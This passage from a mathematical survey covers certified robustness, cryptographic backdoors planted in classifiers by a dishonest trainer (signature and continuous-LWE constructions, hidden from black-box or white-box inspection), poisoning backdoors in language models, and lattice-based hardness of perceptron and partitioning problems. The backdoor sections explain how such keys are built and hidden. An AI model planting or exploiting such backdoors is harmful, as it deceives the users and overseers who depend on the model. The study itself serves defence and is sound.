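Their method fits a polynomial to the labels and cuts it off at a threshold. The difficulty is to keep the polynomial from varying much near a typical input, since even computing its maximum over a small ball is NP-hard in general. Lange and colleagues give the polynomial $Q(x, a)$ an extra variable $a$ that stands for a distance, and require that $Q$ never changes faster with $x$ than it rises with $a$:

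$$\|\nabla_x Q(x,a)\| \le \frac{\partial Q}{\partial a}(x,a).$$

If $y$ is within $r$ of $x$, then on the path from $(x, r)$ to $(y, 0)$, each step toward $y$ raises $Q$ by at most as much as the matching decrease in the second coordinate $a$ lowers it. So $Q(y,0) \le Q(x,r)$. The same argument starting from $(x,-r)$ gives $Q(y,0) \ge Q(x,-r)$. Evaluating $Q(x,r)$ and $Q(x,-r)$ therefore bounds the polynomial over the whole ball, without a search for the worst point. The actual algorithm enforces the condition only approximately and smooths the result.

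The theorem does not contradict the hardness results, because none of their tasks has normally distributed inputs. Lange and colleagues show that learning a class of classifiers this broad requires some such assumption about the inputs. If the inputs are the codewords of an error-correcting code, they are so far apart that any labeling of them is robust, and learning an arbitrary labeling can take exponentially many examples. Their algorithm is also far from practical, since for $d = 784$, $K = 1$ and an excess error of 10 percent, the formula gives $784^{100}$, or about $10^{289}$ steps, even without the constants and logarithms. Neither kind of theorem applies directly to photographs, which are not normally distributed and are not codewords.

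## Backdoored classifiers: what the key holder can do and others cannot

In the examples so far, the hardness came from the data, through signed inputs or labels hidden by a code, but it can also come from whoever trains the model. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a bank that pays another company to train a classifier for loan applications. A dishonest company could deliver an accurate classifier but keep a secret that lets it get any application approved by altering the application's least significant digits. The company could then sell this service to applicants.

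Such a hidden mechanism is a backdoor, and the secret is its key. Formally, a backdoor consists of two efficient algorithms. One trains a classifier $\tilde h$ and outputs a key. The other uses the key to slightly change any input into an adversarial example for $\tilde h$, called a doctored input. People without the key can also produce such examples in one of the paper's two main constructions, but not in the other.

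### A classifier that obeys a signature

Garg and colleagues used signatures to reject tampered inputs. Goldwasser and colleagues use them to give the key holder control. They start with any classifier $h$ that outputs $1$ or $-1$, and divide the bits of its input into a main part $w$, a single bit $y$, and a part $\sigma$ as long as a signature. The backdoored classifier contains the public key and computes

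$$\tilde h(w, y, \sigma) = \begin{cases} (-1)^y & \text{if } \sigma \text{ is a valid signature on } (w, y),\\ h(w, y, \sigma) & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

In a picture with 784 pixels and 256 shades of gray, for example, changing the lowest bit of a pixel's value moves its shade by one step. The lowest bits of 513 pixels can hold $y$ and a 512-bit signature $\sigma$. To force an output, the key holder sets $y$, signs $(w, y)$ and writes the signature into these bits. This changes at most 513 pixels by one shade each, and on average about half of them, since the other bits already have the right value. It works for every picture, so every picture has an adversarial neighbor.

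Without the signing key, nobody can efficiently find even one input on which $\tilde h$ and $h$ differ. Any such input must contain a valid signature, so an attacker who found one efficiently would have forged a signature. An attacker with unlimited computation can find one by exhaustive search. Ordinary pictures almost never contain a valid signature by accident, because otherwise anyone could forge signatures by guessing. The backdoored classifier is therefore as accurate as the original.

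$\tilde h$ can still be easy to fool without the key. If neither input in an adversarial pair contains a valid signature, $\tilde h$ classifies both exactly as $h$ does, so the pair also fools $h$. An attacker without the key must therefore either forge a signature or find an adversarial example for $h$. If an ordinary gradient attack can fool $h$ by changing 20 pixels, the attacker doesn't need the key. The key gives its holder exclusive power only if $h$ was already robust, or at least hard to attack.

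The construction needs only the assumption that one-way functions exist.

### Why earlier examples do not help

A backdoor key is much less useful if people can copy its effect after seeing it used. Goldwasser and colleagues illustrate this with a simpler backdoor that doesn't use signatures. It divides the input bits into 100 groups and uses a secret 100-bit pattern to specify whether each group must contain an odd or even number of ones. The backdoor activates when every group matches the pattern. A given input matches a random pattern with probability $2^{-100}$, and the key holder can make any input match by flipping at most one bit per group. But anyone who knows the groups can recover the whole pattern from a single altered input by counting the ones in each group. The model's weights also have to contain the pattern.

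When the backdoor is built from signatures, the model contains only the public key, and old signatures do not help anyone sign a new input. Goldwasser and colleagues call this property non-replicability. Their definition compares two efficient attackers who both have the full description of $\tilde h$. One can also request doctored versions of as many inputs as its running time allows. The backdoor is non-replicable if, for every attacker with this privilege, some attacker without it finds new adversarial pairs with almost the same probability. The definition is comparative because $h$ may have adversarial examples of its own, which no signature scheme can remove.

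The attacker must not win by returning a doctored input it has already received. The definition as written applies this rule to only one of the two inputs in the pair, but it has to apply to both. Otherwise, the attacker could win by submitting an old pair in reverse order.

With this correction, the proof works by simulation. Suppose an attacker finds a new adversarial pair after seeing doctored inputs. Someone who has seen none can generate a new pair of keys, put the new public key into the model, and run the same attacker on it, using the new signing key to answer all of its requests. Unless the attacker forges a signature, its new adversarial pair contains no valid signature and therefore fools $h$ itself, so it also fools the original $\tilde h$ and can be found without seeing any doctored inputs.

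The signature scheme has to be slightly stronger than usual for this. Ordinary security stops an attacker from signing a new message, but it may let them produce a second valid signature on a message that already has one. The attacker could then write that second signature into the picture to make a new doctored input. One-way functions are also enough to build schemes that prevent this.

### What the weights give away

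The signature backdoor is hidden only from people with black-box access. They cannot efficiently find an input on which $\tilde h$ and $h$ differ, so they cannot tell which of the two they are querying. Someone who has the weights may recognize the part of the network that checks signatures, and could then remove it to recover $h$. But the weights do not help anyone produce a doctored input, because they do not contain the signing key.

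A trainer who installs a signature check sets the check's weights directly. Many backdoors studied in practice instead enter a model through poisoned training data, where an attacker labels some examples according to a secret rule and normal training teaches the model that rule. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) proves that labels alone cannot install a rule that nobody else can learn. If training on $m$ labeled examples makes a model follow the rule, the training procedure is an efficient learner for that rule, and a defender with $m$ such examples can run the same procedure.

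Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. When the rule depended on one secret position in the input, the attacker's success at installing it and the defender's success at reconstructing it rose together. Both stayed at chance when learning the rule amounted to solving a close relative of the learning with errors (LWE) problem.

The theorem assumes the defender has representative examples of doctored inputs, which may be hard to get. It also concerns recognizing doctored inputs rather than producing them. If a training procedure could learn a signature check from labeled examples, a defender could learn it too but would still be unable to use the backdoor.

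### Continuous learning with errors

Goldwasser and colleagues also wanted a backdoor that stays hidden from people who have all the weights. They built one for random Fourier features, a cheap method for learning complicated boundaries between classes. The classifier outputs the sign of

$$f(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{m} w_i \cos\bigl(2\pi(g_i \cdot x + b_i)\bigr).$$

Each $g_i$ is a list of $d$ independent random numbers from a standard normal distribution, and each $b_i$ is a random number between 0 and 1. Training sets only the weights $w_i$.

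The backdoor relies on continuous learning with errors, a version of LWE with real numbers in place of whole numbers. Bruna, Regev and colleagues introduced it in *Continuous LWE* (2020). Fix a secret vector $s$ of length 1 in $d$ dimensions. Each sample is a pair $(y, z)$, where $y$ consists of $d$ independent standard normal numbers and

$$z = \gamma\,(y \cdot s) + e \pmod 1.$$

Here $e$ is a small random error, $\gamma$ is a fixed scale, and "mod 1" keeps only the fractional part. The problem is to distinguish these samples from pairs in which $z$ is uniformly random between 0 and 1 and independent of $y$.

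For example, let $s = (0.6, 0.8)$ and $\gamma = 3$. If $y = (0.5, -1.2)$, then $y \cdot s = -0.66$, and three times this is $-1.98$, which is $0.02$ modulo 1. With an error of $0.01$, the published value is $z = 0.03$. In two dimensions one could find $s$ by trying many directions, but the number of directions to try grows exponentially with $d$.

Bruna and colleagues proved that continuous LWE is hard if $\gamma$ is at least $2\sqrt d$ and the errors are not too small, assuming that no efficient quantum algorithm can find approximately shortest vectors in every lattice. *Continuous LWE is as Hard as LWE* (2022) gives a simpler proof by showing that an efficient algorithm for continuous LWE could be used to solve ordinary LWE efficiently.

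In the backdoored classifier, the key is a vector $k$, and the trainer draws the $g_i$ from a distribution related to continuous LWE in which $g_i \cdot k$ is almost exactly half an odd number, such as $\tfrac12$ or $-\tfrac32$. If the lattice assumption holds, no efficient algorithm can tell the resulting classifier from an honest one, even with all the weights and the training data. Adding $k$ to an input shifts the angle inside each cosine by nearly an odd multiple of $\pi$, which reverses its sign:

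$$\cos\bigl(2\pi(g_i \cdot (x + k) + b_i)\bigr) \approx -\cos\bigl(2\pi(g_i \cdot x + b_i)\bigr).$$

Every term of the sum changes sign, so $f(x)$ does too, whatever the trained weights are. The proof requires that $f(x)$ not be too close to zero, because each cosine is only approximately negated.

The key $k$ can be sparse. For any whole number $c$, there is a version in which $k$ has about $d^{1/c}$ nonzero coordinates and length $2d^{1/(2c)}$. With $d = 10{,}000$ and $c = 2$, adding $k$ changes 100 coordinates, and $k$ has length 20. Unlike the signature backdoor, this one is easy to copy. The doctored input is always $x + k$, so anyone who sees an input before and after doctoring can subtract to find $k$ and use it from then on.

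### An attacker who outdoes the key

Goldwasser and colleagues argued that attacks using their key are more powerful than ordinary ones. The key holder changes an input by about $d^{\epsilon}$ for some small $\epsilon > 0$, whereas they said naturally occurring adversarial examples need a change of about $\sqrt d$. But the $\sqrt d$ figure comes from theorems that guarantee an adversarial example within that distance and do not rule out much closer ones.

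In the construction from continuous LWE, an efficient attacker without the key can succeed with a smaller change than the key holder makes. Bogdanov and colleagues report this observation and credit it to Miranda Christ and Sam Gunn. They express it in terms of backdoor strength, which for small-change examples is the smallest change with which an efficient attacker succeeds without the key, divided by the change the key holder makes. A strength above one means that the key gives its holder an advantage, but in this construction the strength is below one.

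A short calculation shows why. Add a random vector $u$ to the input, with independent normal coordinates and a typical length of $r$. Each $g_i$ has length close to $\sqrt d$, so $g_i \cdot u$ follows a bell curve with standard deviation close to $r$. Averaging a cosine over such a random shift shrinks it by a fixed factor, which gives

$$\mathbb{E}\,f(x + u) \approx e^{-2\pi^2 r^2} f(x).$$

For $r = \tfrac12$, the factor is about 0.007, so the average output after a random shift of length one half is less than 1 percent of its original value. Positive and negative outputs almost cancel, so in a typical network of this kind, about half of the shifts change the answer, and the attacker only has to try a few. A key with ten nonzero coordinates has length $2\sqrt{10} \approx 6.3$, more than 12 times the length of these shifts.

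An experiment in *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features* (Collins, Cumberland and colleagues, 2026) supports this calculation. The classifier had 64 input coordinates and 1,200 cosines, and its key had ten nonzero coordinates. Adding the real key changed 87 percent of the predictions, or more than 99 percent with better parameters, while adding a random fake key changed 49 percent. Collins and colleagues describe 49 percent as chance level and conclude that the backdoor responds specifically to its key.

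A 49 percent success rate for random vectors is high enough that attackers without the key can produce adversarial examples too. If the vectors succeed independently of one another, an attacker who tries ten of them on the same input fails about once in 800 attempts. The real key would give exclusive power only if random vectors of similar size changed almost no predictions. The key adds only reliability, since one fixed vector works for nearly every input and its holder does not need to query the classifier.

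Goldwasser and colleagues sketch another white-box backdoor, for random ReLU networks, whose key also gives little or no advantage. The network compares the average output of its hidden units with a threshold. Inputs have length 1, and the key is a secret direction in which the planted weights vary more than in others. If their variance is twice as large in that direction, moving a typical input by 1.5 along it multiplies the average by about $\sqrt{5.5} \approx 2.35$. An attacker without the key can make the input 2.5 times as large, which is also a move of length 1.5 and multiplies the average by 2.5. The key helps for long enough moves, but an attacker without it never needs to move the input more than $\sqrt2$ times as far as the key holder to get the same effect.

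### Hidden is not the same as hard to exploit

A backdoor that is hidden from people who have the weights cannot make adversarial examples harder to find than they are in honest models. If an efficient attack succeeds on 90 percent of honest models, it must succeed on almost exactly 90 percent of backdoored ones. Otherwise, anyone with the weights could efficiently tell the two kinds of model apart by running the attack and checking whether it worked, and the backdoor would not be hidden. For the same reason, an efficient attack that fails on honest models also fails on backdoored ones.

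The key to a perfectly hidden backdoor gives its holder an advantage only if honestly trained models are already hard to attack, and classifiers based on random Fourier features are not. But Bogdanov and colleagues have since built a hidden, provably strong backdoor for finding collisions, in networks where collisions are hard to find even without a backdoor.

In the signature construction, by contrast, the backdoored classifier's adversarial examples are as hard to find as the original classifier's, even for someone who has the weights but not the key. However, the weights may reveal that the backdoor exists. Goldwasser and colleagues left open whether a natural training method can have a backdoor that is both non-replicable and hidden from people with the weights.

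### Consequences for certifying robustness

Suppose a training method always produced robust classifiers, meaning ones with no adversarial examples close to their inputs, and someone planted an undetectable backdoor in one. Every input to the backdoored classifier would have an adversarial example nearby, yet no efficient algorithm could distinguish this classifier from a robust one. An efficient certifier would therefore approve robust and backdoored classifiers at about the same rate, so one that never approved a backdoored classifier would have to reject almost all of the robust ones.

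The argument is sound, but its scope depends on the backdoor. With signatures, it applies to any robust training method, but only to certifiers with black-box access. A certifier that reads the weights might detect the signature check. Even certifiers that have the weights cannot detect the backdoor built with random Fourier features, but the honest classifiers in that construction are not robust at the distance the key requires. A certifier could correctly reject every classifier, honest or backdoored, so this construction alone does not show that certifying robust models from their weights is infeasible.

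Kalavasis and colleagues (2024) use program obfuscation to extend white-box backdoors to more classes of networks, including language models. Obfuscation rewrites a program to hide how it works without changing what it computes. Bogdanov and colleagues object that even the honest networks in this construction must contain obfuscated circuits, which makes them inefficient and unlike the networks people normally train.

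Wurm points out that the backdoor results and the NP-hardness of verification do not imply each other, because NP-hardness concerns only the worst case, whereas the backdoor results rest on a cryptographic assumption and apply to models that a dishonest trainer can generate at will.

A user can avoid the problem by changing the model instead of certifying it as delivered. Goldwasser and colleagues analyze smoothing, in which the user adds random noise to the input many times and averages the outputs. If the original outputs lie between $-1$ and $1$ and the noise has standard deviation $\sigma$ in each coordinate, the smoothed classifier $H$ satisfies

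$$|H(x) - H(x')| \le \frac{e\sqrt2}{\sigma}\,\|x - x'\|.$$

This holds for every model, however maliciously someone has built it. Smoothing may reduce accuracy, but the user can measure that on test data.

The theorem's guarantee is weak for inputs of realistic size. In one of the paper's examples, the true function changes so slowly that smoothing at most triples an average error of $\varepsilon$. The smoothed output then changes by at most a quarter if at most about $\varepsilon^2\sqrt d/237$ of the $d$ input bits change. For $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the input must have about 560 million bits before the guarantee covers even one changed bit. More noise would protect against larger changes but reduce accuracy further. The user also has to know roughly how large the doctored changes are, and a trainer who knows the noise level in advance can design the backdoor to use larger ones.

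## Random projections: collisions that exist and cannot be found

Collisions can be hard to find even without signatures, codes or a dishonest trainer. Multiplying the input by a matrix of random numbers, a standard way to compress data, is enough. The matrix $A$ has $m$ rows and $n$ columns, with $n$ larger than $m$, and its entries are independent draws from a standard normal distribution. Multiplying by $A$ turns a list $x$ of $n$ numbers into a shorter list $Ax$ of $m$ numbers.

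For any fixed $x$, each coordinate of $Ax$ follows a bell curve with standard deviation $\|x\|$, so $\|Ax\|$ is close to $\sqrt m\,\|x\|$. Apart from the factor $\sqrt m$, the matrix roughly preserves lengths and, because it is linear, distances between points. The Johnson-Lindenstrauss lemma of 1984 extends this to whole data sets. To keep all lengths accurate to within a fraction $\epsilon$, $m$ only has to be proportional to the logarithm of the number of points, divided by $\epsilon^2$. The lemma assumes that the points are chosen independently of $A$.

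An attacker who has $A$ can choose points for which the lemma fails. Bogdanov, Rosen and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Robustness of Hypergrid Johnson-Lindenstrauss*, study how badly it can fail. Given $A$, the attacker looks for a nonzero vector $x$ of whole numbers between $-B$ and $B$ such that

$$\|Ax\| < \kappa\,\|x\|\,\sqrt m.$$

A smaller $\kappa$ means a stronger contraction, and a vector chosen without looking at $A$ has $\kappa$ close to 1. Every vector with a small $\kappa$ gives a collision. For example, $x = (1, 0, -1)$ is the difference between the inputs $(1,0,0)$ and $(0,0,1)$, and their outputs differ by $Ax$.

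### Why the entries must be whole and bounded

Without both restrictions on $x$, the problem is easy. For example, if $m = 1$, $n = 2$, $A = (1.37, -0.52)$ and the entries of $x$ can be any real numbers, then $x = (0.52, 1.37)$ gives $Ax = 0$, a perfect collision. Whenever $n > m$, the kernel of $A$ contains nonzero vectors like this one, and elimination finds them quickly.

Neither bounding the entries nor requiring whole numbers is enough by itself. With only a bound, the attacker can shrink the kernel vector to about $(0.38, 1)$, and with only whole numbers, the attacker can multiply the original vector by 100 and use $(52, 137)$. If the entries of $A$ have more decimals, the attacker can multiply a kernel vector by a large number and round the result. Rounding changes each entry by at most one half, so as the multiplier grows, $\|Ax\|$ stays bounded while $\|x\|$ grows without limit,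 and $\kappa$ tends to zero.

With both restrictions and $B = 1$, the example has only four candidates, counting a vector and its negative as one. The best is $(0, 1)$, with an output of size 0.52. Digital data usually satisfy both restrictions. Pixel values, for instance, are whole numbers from 0 to 255, so their differences are whole numbers from $-255$ to $255$.

Hiding the matrix would not restore the lemma's guarantee. Bogdanov and colleagues cite an attack by Gribelyuk and others that uses only queries to an unknown linear map to find a bounded integer vector whose length the map distorts. That attack works for $\kappa$ close to 1. The hardness results below concern much smaller $\kappa$ and hold even against white-box attackers, who know all of $A$.

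### The existence threshold

A count of the candidates shows how small $\kappa$ can be before solutions disappear. There are $(2B+1)^n - 1$ nonzero vectors to choose from. For each of them, the coordinates of $Ax/\|x\|$ are $m$ independent standard normal numbers. One such number lies between $-\kappa$ and $\kappa$ with probability about $0.8\kappa$, so all $m$ do with probability about $(0.8\kappa)^m$. A solution only needs their combined length to be below $\kappa\sqrt m$, which is slightly more likely. Its probability is $(c\kappa)^m$ for some $c$ between 0.7 and 1.7. The expected number of solutions is therefore

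$$\bigl((2B+1)^n - 1\bigr)\,(c\kappa)^m,$$

which equals 1 when $\kappa$ is about $(2B+1)^{-n/m}$, up to a constant factor. This is the existence threshold. For $n = 10{,}000$, $m = 100$ and $B = 1$, it is $3^{-100}$, or about $10^{-48}$.

Far below the threshold, the expected number of solutions is close to zero, so there are almost certainly none. Above it, the expected number alone does not prove that a typical matrix has a solution, because a few unusual matrices could account for most of it. For the closely related problem in which every entry is $1$ or $-1$, Bogdanov and colleagues cite proofs by several groups that the expected number does give the true threshold.

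A cruder argument gives near certainty in the example. Unless $A$ is extremely unusual, it sends all $2^{10{,}000}$ inputs made of zeros and ones into a ball of radius about 5,500 in 100 dimensions. If all the outputs were at least $\delta$ apart, balls of radius $\delta/2$ around them would not overlap. That many balls fit only if $\delta$ is below about $10^{-26}$, so two of the outputs must be within about $10^{-26}$ of each other. The difference between their inputs has a $\kappa$ below $10^{-27}$.

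### What efficient algorithms reach

When $n$ is much larger than $m$, the best known efficient method is an online algorithm, which reads the columns of $A$ one at a time and sets each entry of $x$ before reading the next column. Bogdanov and colleagues adapted it from a 2020 algorithm by Bansal and Spencer. For $B = 1$, the adapted version keeps a running total $y$ and either adds or subtracts each new column, whichever leaves $y$ shorter.

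Suppose $y$ currently has length $L$. The new column has a component along $y$ of typical size 0.8, and the column's total squared length is about $m$. With the better sign, the component along $y$ points backward, and the squared length of $y$ changes on average by about

$$-1.6\,L + m.$$

This is zero at $L \approx 0.63m$. The vector $y$ tends to shrink when it is longer than that and to grow when it is shorter, so its final length is about $0.63m$ however many columns there are. Since $x$ has length $\sqrt n$, we get $\kappa \approx 0.63m/(\sqrt m\,\sqrt n) = 0.63\sqrt{m/n}$. For $n = 10{,}000$ and $m = 100$, $\kappa$ is about 0.06, and the algorithm leaves $Ax$ with a length of about 63, compared with about 1,000 for random signs.

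Larger entries in $x$ reduce $\kappa$ by a further factor of $B$. If $B = 8$, the algorithm adds or subtracts 8 times each column for most of the run, which makes $x$ long but also leaves $y$ eight times as long. It then switches to multiples of 4, then 2, then 1, and $y$ shrinks at each stage to match the smaller steps. At the end, $y$ has a length proportional to $m$, but $x$ is still about eight times as long as before, so $\kappa$ is about $\sqrt{m/n}/B$, up to a constant. Each stage needs a number of columns proportional to $m$, so $n$ must be at least a constant times $m\log B$.

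Kernel rounding does not have this requirement. The attacker takes a random kernel vector, scales it so that nearly all its entries lie between $-B$ and $B$, and rounds them to whole numbers. The unrounded vector has $Ax = 0$, so only the rounding errors contribute to the output. These errors are typically 0.3 per entry, while the entries are typically about $B/\sqrt{\log B}$ in size. So $\kappa$ is proportional to $\sqrt{\log B}/B$ for any $n > m$, and adding columns does not reduce it. For $B = 1$, rounding amounts to keeping only the signs, and $\kappa$ is about 0.6.

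In their 2026 paper on backdoors, Bogdanov and colleagues compared the online algorithm with kernel rounding for $n = 100$ and $B = 1$, taking the best of 100 runs of each. The online algorithm's output was a third as long as kernel rounding's for $m = 10$ and about 60 percent as long for $m = 30$.

The algorithmic threshold is therefore $\sqrt{m/n}/B$, up to logarithmic factors. It falls only as the inverse square root of $n/m$, whereas the existence threshold falls exponentially in $n/m$.

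### From a solver to a shorter lattice vector

The failure of known algorithms is weak evidence of hardness. *Symmetric Perceptrons, Number Partitioning and Lattices* (Vafa and Vaikuntanathan, 2025) gives much better evidence by reducing worst-case lattice problems to the symmetric binary perceptron problem. This problem asks for a vector $x$ whose entries are all $1$ or $-1$, such that every coordinate of $Ax$ is at most $\kappa\sqrt n$ in absolute value.

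The reduction starts with a basis of long vectors for a lattice in $m$ dimensions, which may be the hardest such lattice. It uses an algorithm that solves random instances of the perceptron problem to find a shorter lattice vector. The earlier lattice with basis vectors $(14, 7)$ and $(9, 4)$ can illustrate the steps.

1. *Draw random points.* Draw $n$ points from a bell curve in $m$ dimensions. Suppose two of them are $(1.7, 0.6)$ and $(-1.2, 1.6)$.
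2. *Reduce them modulo the lattice.* Write each point as a combination of the basis vectors and keep only the fractional parts of the coefficients. The first point is $-0.2$ times $(14,7)$ plus $0.5$ times $(9,4)$, which leaves $(0.8, 0.5)$. The second leaves $(0.743, 0.6)$.
3. *Run the solver.* Use these fractional parts as the columns of $A$. The solver returns signs for which the signed sum of the columns is small. Here, the first column minus the second is $(0.057, -0.1)$.
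4. *Translate back.* Apply the same signs to the original points, which gives $(2.9, -1)$. This misses a lattice point by $0.057$ times $(14,7)$ minus $0.1$ times $(9,4)$, or $(-0.1, 0)$. Subtracting the error gives $(3, -1)$.

The result is a lattice vector of length 3.2, while the basis vectors have lengths 15.7 and 9.8.

The second step turns a worst-case problem into an average-case one. For any lattice, the fractional parts are almost uniform if the bell curve is wide enough. The necessary width depends on the lattice but not on the basis. The solver therefore receives a nearly uniform random matrix whatever the lattice, so no lattice makes the rare inputs on which it fails noticeably more likely. To get normal entries instead of uniform ones, the reduction adds suitable random whole numbers to the fractional parts and rescales the result. Adding whole numbers is harmless because only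 the fractional parts matter.

The fourth step works because the entries of $x$ are integers, so the integer parts dropped in the second step add up to a lattice vector. The random points contribute an amount to the new vector's length that does not depend on the basis. The error adds at most an eighth of the length of the longest basis vector, provided every coordinate of the signed sum is below $1/(8m)$. As long as the basis is much longer than necessary, the new vector is shorter than the longest basis vector. The reduction repeats this, replacing long vectors until the whole basis is within a polynomial factor of the shortest possible. To avoid getting the same vector again, it shifts one of the random points by a chosen target, which moves the output close to that target.

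The solver doesn't have to be reliable, because the reduction can check each answer and try again.

Vafa and Vaikuntanathan show that if lattice problems are hard to approximate within polynomial factors, no efficient algorithm reaches $\kappa = (m/n)^{1/2+\varepsilon}$ for any fixed $\varepsilon > 0$. Known algorithms reach about $(m/n)^{1/2}$, which Gamarnik, Kızıldağ, Perkins and Xu conjectured in 2022 is essentially optimal. Their result establishes the conjecture up to $\varepsilon$, but only when $n$ is a very high power of $m$. For $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the proof uses more than $m^{16}$ columns, and over $10^{47}$ when $m = 100$.

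Bogdanov and colleagues cover smaller $n$ with a shorter argument from continuous LWE, the problem behind one of the white-box backdoors described earlier. Its samples here are the columns $a_i$ of $A$ with numbers $b_i$, which are either all equal to $s \cdot a_i + e_i$ modulo 1, for a secret $s$ and small errors $e_i$, or all purely random. Suppose an attacker can find a whole-number vector $x$ with small entries for which $Ax$ is also small. In the first case,

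$$b \cdot x = s \cdot (Ax) + e \cdot x \pmod 1,$$

which is close to zero because both terms on the right are small. In the second case, $b \cdot x$ is uniformly random modulo 1. Checking whether it lies within a quarter of a whole number therefore distinguishes the two cases. It follows that no efficient algorithm reaches a $\kappa$ slightly below $1/(B\sqrt n)$, for any $n$ and $B$ that are polynomial in $m$. According to Vafa and Vaikuntanathan, the continuous LWE route needs a somewhat stronger assumption about lattices than their own reduction does.

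The following table gives the resulting values of $\kappa$ for the running example and for 784-pixel grayscale images compressed to 256 numbers.

| | $n = 10{,}000$, $m = 100$, $B = 1$ | $n = 784$, $m = 256$, $B = 255$ |
|---|---|---|
| Vector chosen without looking at $A$ | 1 | 1 |
| Kernel rounding | 0.6 | 0.008 |
| Online algorithm | 0.06 | too few columns |
| Lattice-based hardness begins | near 0.01 | near 0.0001 |
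| Existence threshold | $10^{-48}$ | $5 \times 10^{-9}$ |

The hardness theorem is asymptotic. It shows that efficient algorithms fail as $m$ grows, and the table's hardness thresholds ignore constants and a factor of $n^{\varepsilon}$. The theorem therefore does not guarantee that finding a vector with $\kappa = 0.005$ takes a long time for a matrix with 100 rows.

Both proofs stop where the coordinates of $Ax$ have size about 1, which corresponds to $\kappa = 0.01$ for a vector of length 100. In their paper on backdoors, Bogdanov and colleagues state the assumption that no efficient algorithm finds a nonzero $x$ with bounded integer entries for which every coordinate of $Ax$ has size at most $m^{-\varepsilon}$. The proofs cannot rule out larger outputs because they use only the size of $Ax$ and the bound on the entries of $x$. The vector $(1, 0, \dots, 0)$ meets that bound, and it selects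 a single column of $A$, whose entries typically have size 1. This vector is too short to make $\kappa$ small, so a proof that covers the range up to 0.06 would have to use the fact that $x$ is long.

### The overlap gap property

In the running example, the only evidence of hardness for $\kappa$ between about 0.01 and 0.06 is how the solutions are arranged. A problem has the overlap gap property if any two of its near-optimal solutions are either close together or far apart, never at an intermediate distance. David Gamarnik's survey *The Overlap Gap Property* (2021) distinguishes this property from having many local optima and describes a version that forbids certain groups of several solutions. *Turing in the shadows of Nobel and Abel* (2025) traces the first proof that such a gap makes a class of algorithms fail to a 2017 paper on random graphs.

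Bogdanov and colleagues prove the version for groups. If $\kappa$ is well below

$$\frac{1}{B}\sqrt{\frac{m}{n\,\log(n/m)}},$$

then for almost every matrix there is some number $r$ such that no $r$ solutions all lie at nearly the same small angle from one another. The formula gives about 0.05 in the running example, again ignoring constants.

The proof counts groups of vectors. Given one solution, relatively few vectors lie at an angle of a few times $\kappa$ from it, because the angle is so small. The probability that each is also a solution is exponentially small in $m$, since $A$ would have to shrink the difference between the two vectors as well. Below the stated value of $\kappa$, the number of these vectors times this probability is less than one, so requiring another vector in each group reduces the expected number of groups. With enough vectors per group, the expected number is close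 to zero.

This rules out algorithms like the online one. Suppose such an algorithm is run on $r$ matrices that share their first $t$ columns and are otherwise independent. The outputs are identical when $t = n$, because the matrices are, and nearly perpendicular when $t = 0$. Each shared column changes the angles between the outputs only slightly, so for some $t$ all the angles must fall in the forbidden range. The theorem also applies to solutions of different matrices that share columns in this way, so at least one of the $r$ outputs is not a solution.

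The argument covers only algorithms for which the length of $x$ is almost the same on every run, as it is for the online algorithm described above. Bogdanov and colleagues conjecture that even without this restriction, no online algorithm gets below about $0.63\sqrt{m/n}/B$ when $m/n$ is small.

Overlap gaps only rule out stable algorithms, whose output changes little when the input changes slightly, so an algorithm that reads the whole matrix at once may not be affected. *Some easy optimization problems have the overlap-gap property* (2024) gives two examples. One is solving systems of equations modulo 2, where elimination succeeds although the solutions are far apart. The other is finding the shortest path in a random graph, where even simple, stable methods work. The first example is more worrying here because lattice algorithms also exploit algebraic structure and can be very sensitive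 to small changes in the input. Vafa and Vaikuntanathan ask whether such algorithms could improve on the known methods for perceptrons.

*Stable algorithms cannot reliably find isolated perceptron solutions* (2026) describes a conjecture that, at every fixed ratio of $m$ to $n$, perceptron solutions are clustered and typical ones are isolated from all others. Yet efficient algorithms find solutions at some of these ratios. Having isolated typical solutions therefore doesn't make a problem hard, because an algorithm may find atypical ones.

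The two kinds of evidence also apply to different limits. The overlap gap theorem applies when $m/n$, $B$ and $\kappa$ stay fixed as $n$ grows, while the lattice-based theorem requires $\kappa$ to tend to zero. If $n$ is proportional to $m$ and $B$ is fixed, the existence threshold $(2B+1)^{-n/m}$ is constant, so there are no solutions in the range that the lattice theorem covers. It is open whether lattice assumptions imply any hardness in this case. If the entries can be large, solutions can exist in that range. For $n = 2m$ and $B = m$, they exist for $\kappa$ down to about $1/(4m^2)$, and the lattice theorem applies once $\kappa$ is slightly below $1/m^{1.5}$.

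It is also open whether the hardness of lattice problems implies that the asymmetric perceptron is hard. In that problem, every coordinate of $Ax$ must be above a given value, rather than close to zero.

### Number partitioning

With a single row, the perceptron problem becomes number partitioning, the task of splitting a list of numbers into two groups whose sums are as close as possible. Each entry of $x$, $1$ or $-1$, specifies the group for the corresponding number. The worst-case version is NP-complete, but that does not show that the problem is hard for random lists.

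Karmarkar and Karp found the best known efficient method in 1982. It repeatedly takes the two largest numbers and replaces them with their difference, which amounts to putting them in opposite groups. For the list 8, 7, 6, 5, 4, the steps are

$$8,7,6,5,4 \;\to\; 6,5,4,1 \;\to\; 4,1,1 \;\to\; 3,1 \;\to\; 2.$$

The method ends with the groups $\{4, 5, 7\}$ and $\{6, 8\}$, whose sums differ by 2. A perfect split exists, since $8 + 7 = 6 + 5 + 4$.

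For $n$ random numbers from a standard normal distribution, there are $2^n$ ways to assign signs, and the best achieves a $\kappa$ of about $2^{-n}$. The method of Karmarkar and Karp reaches $2^{-\Theta(\log^2 n)}$, where $\Theta$ hides a constant factor. Vafa and Vaikuntanathan prove that no efficient algorithm reaches $2^{-(\log n)^{3+\varepsilon}}$ for any fixed $\varepsilon > 0$. With a million numbers and logarithms to base 2, and ignoring constants and $\varepsilon$, the exponents are:

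- about 400 for Karmarkar and Karp's method,
- about 7,900 for the point where proven hardness begins,
- 1,000,000 for the best solution that exists.

With a thousand numbers, $\log^3 n$ is already about 990, so the theorem covers almost no range in which solutions exist.

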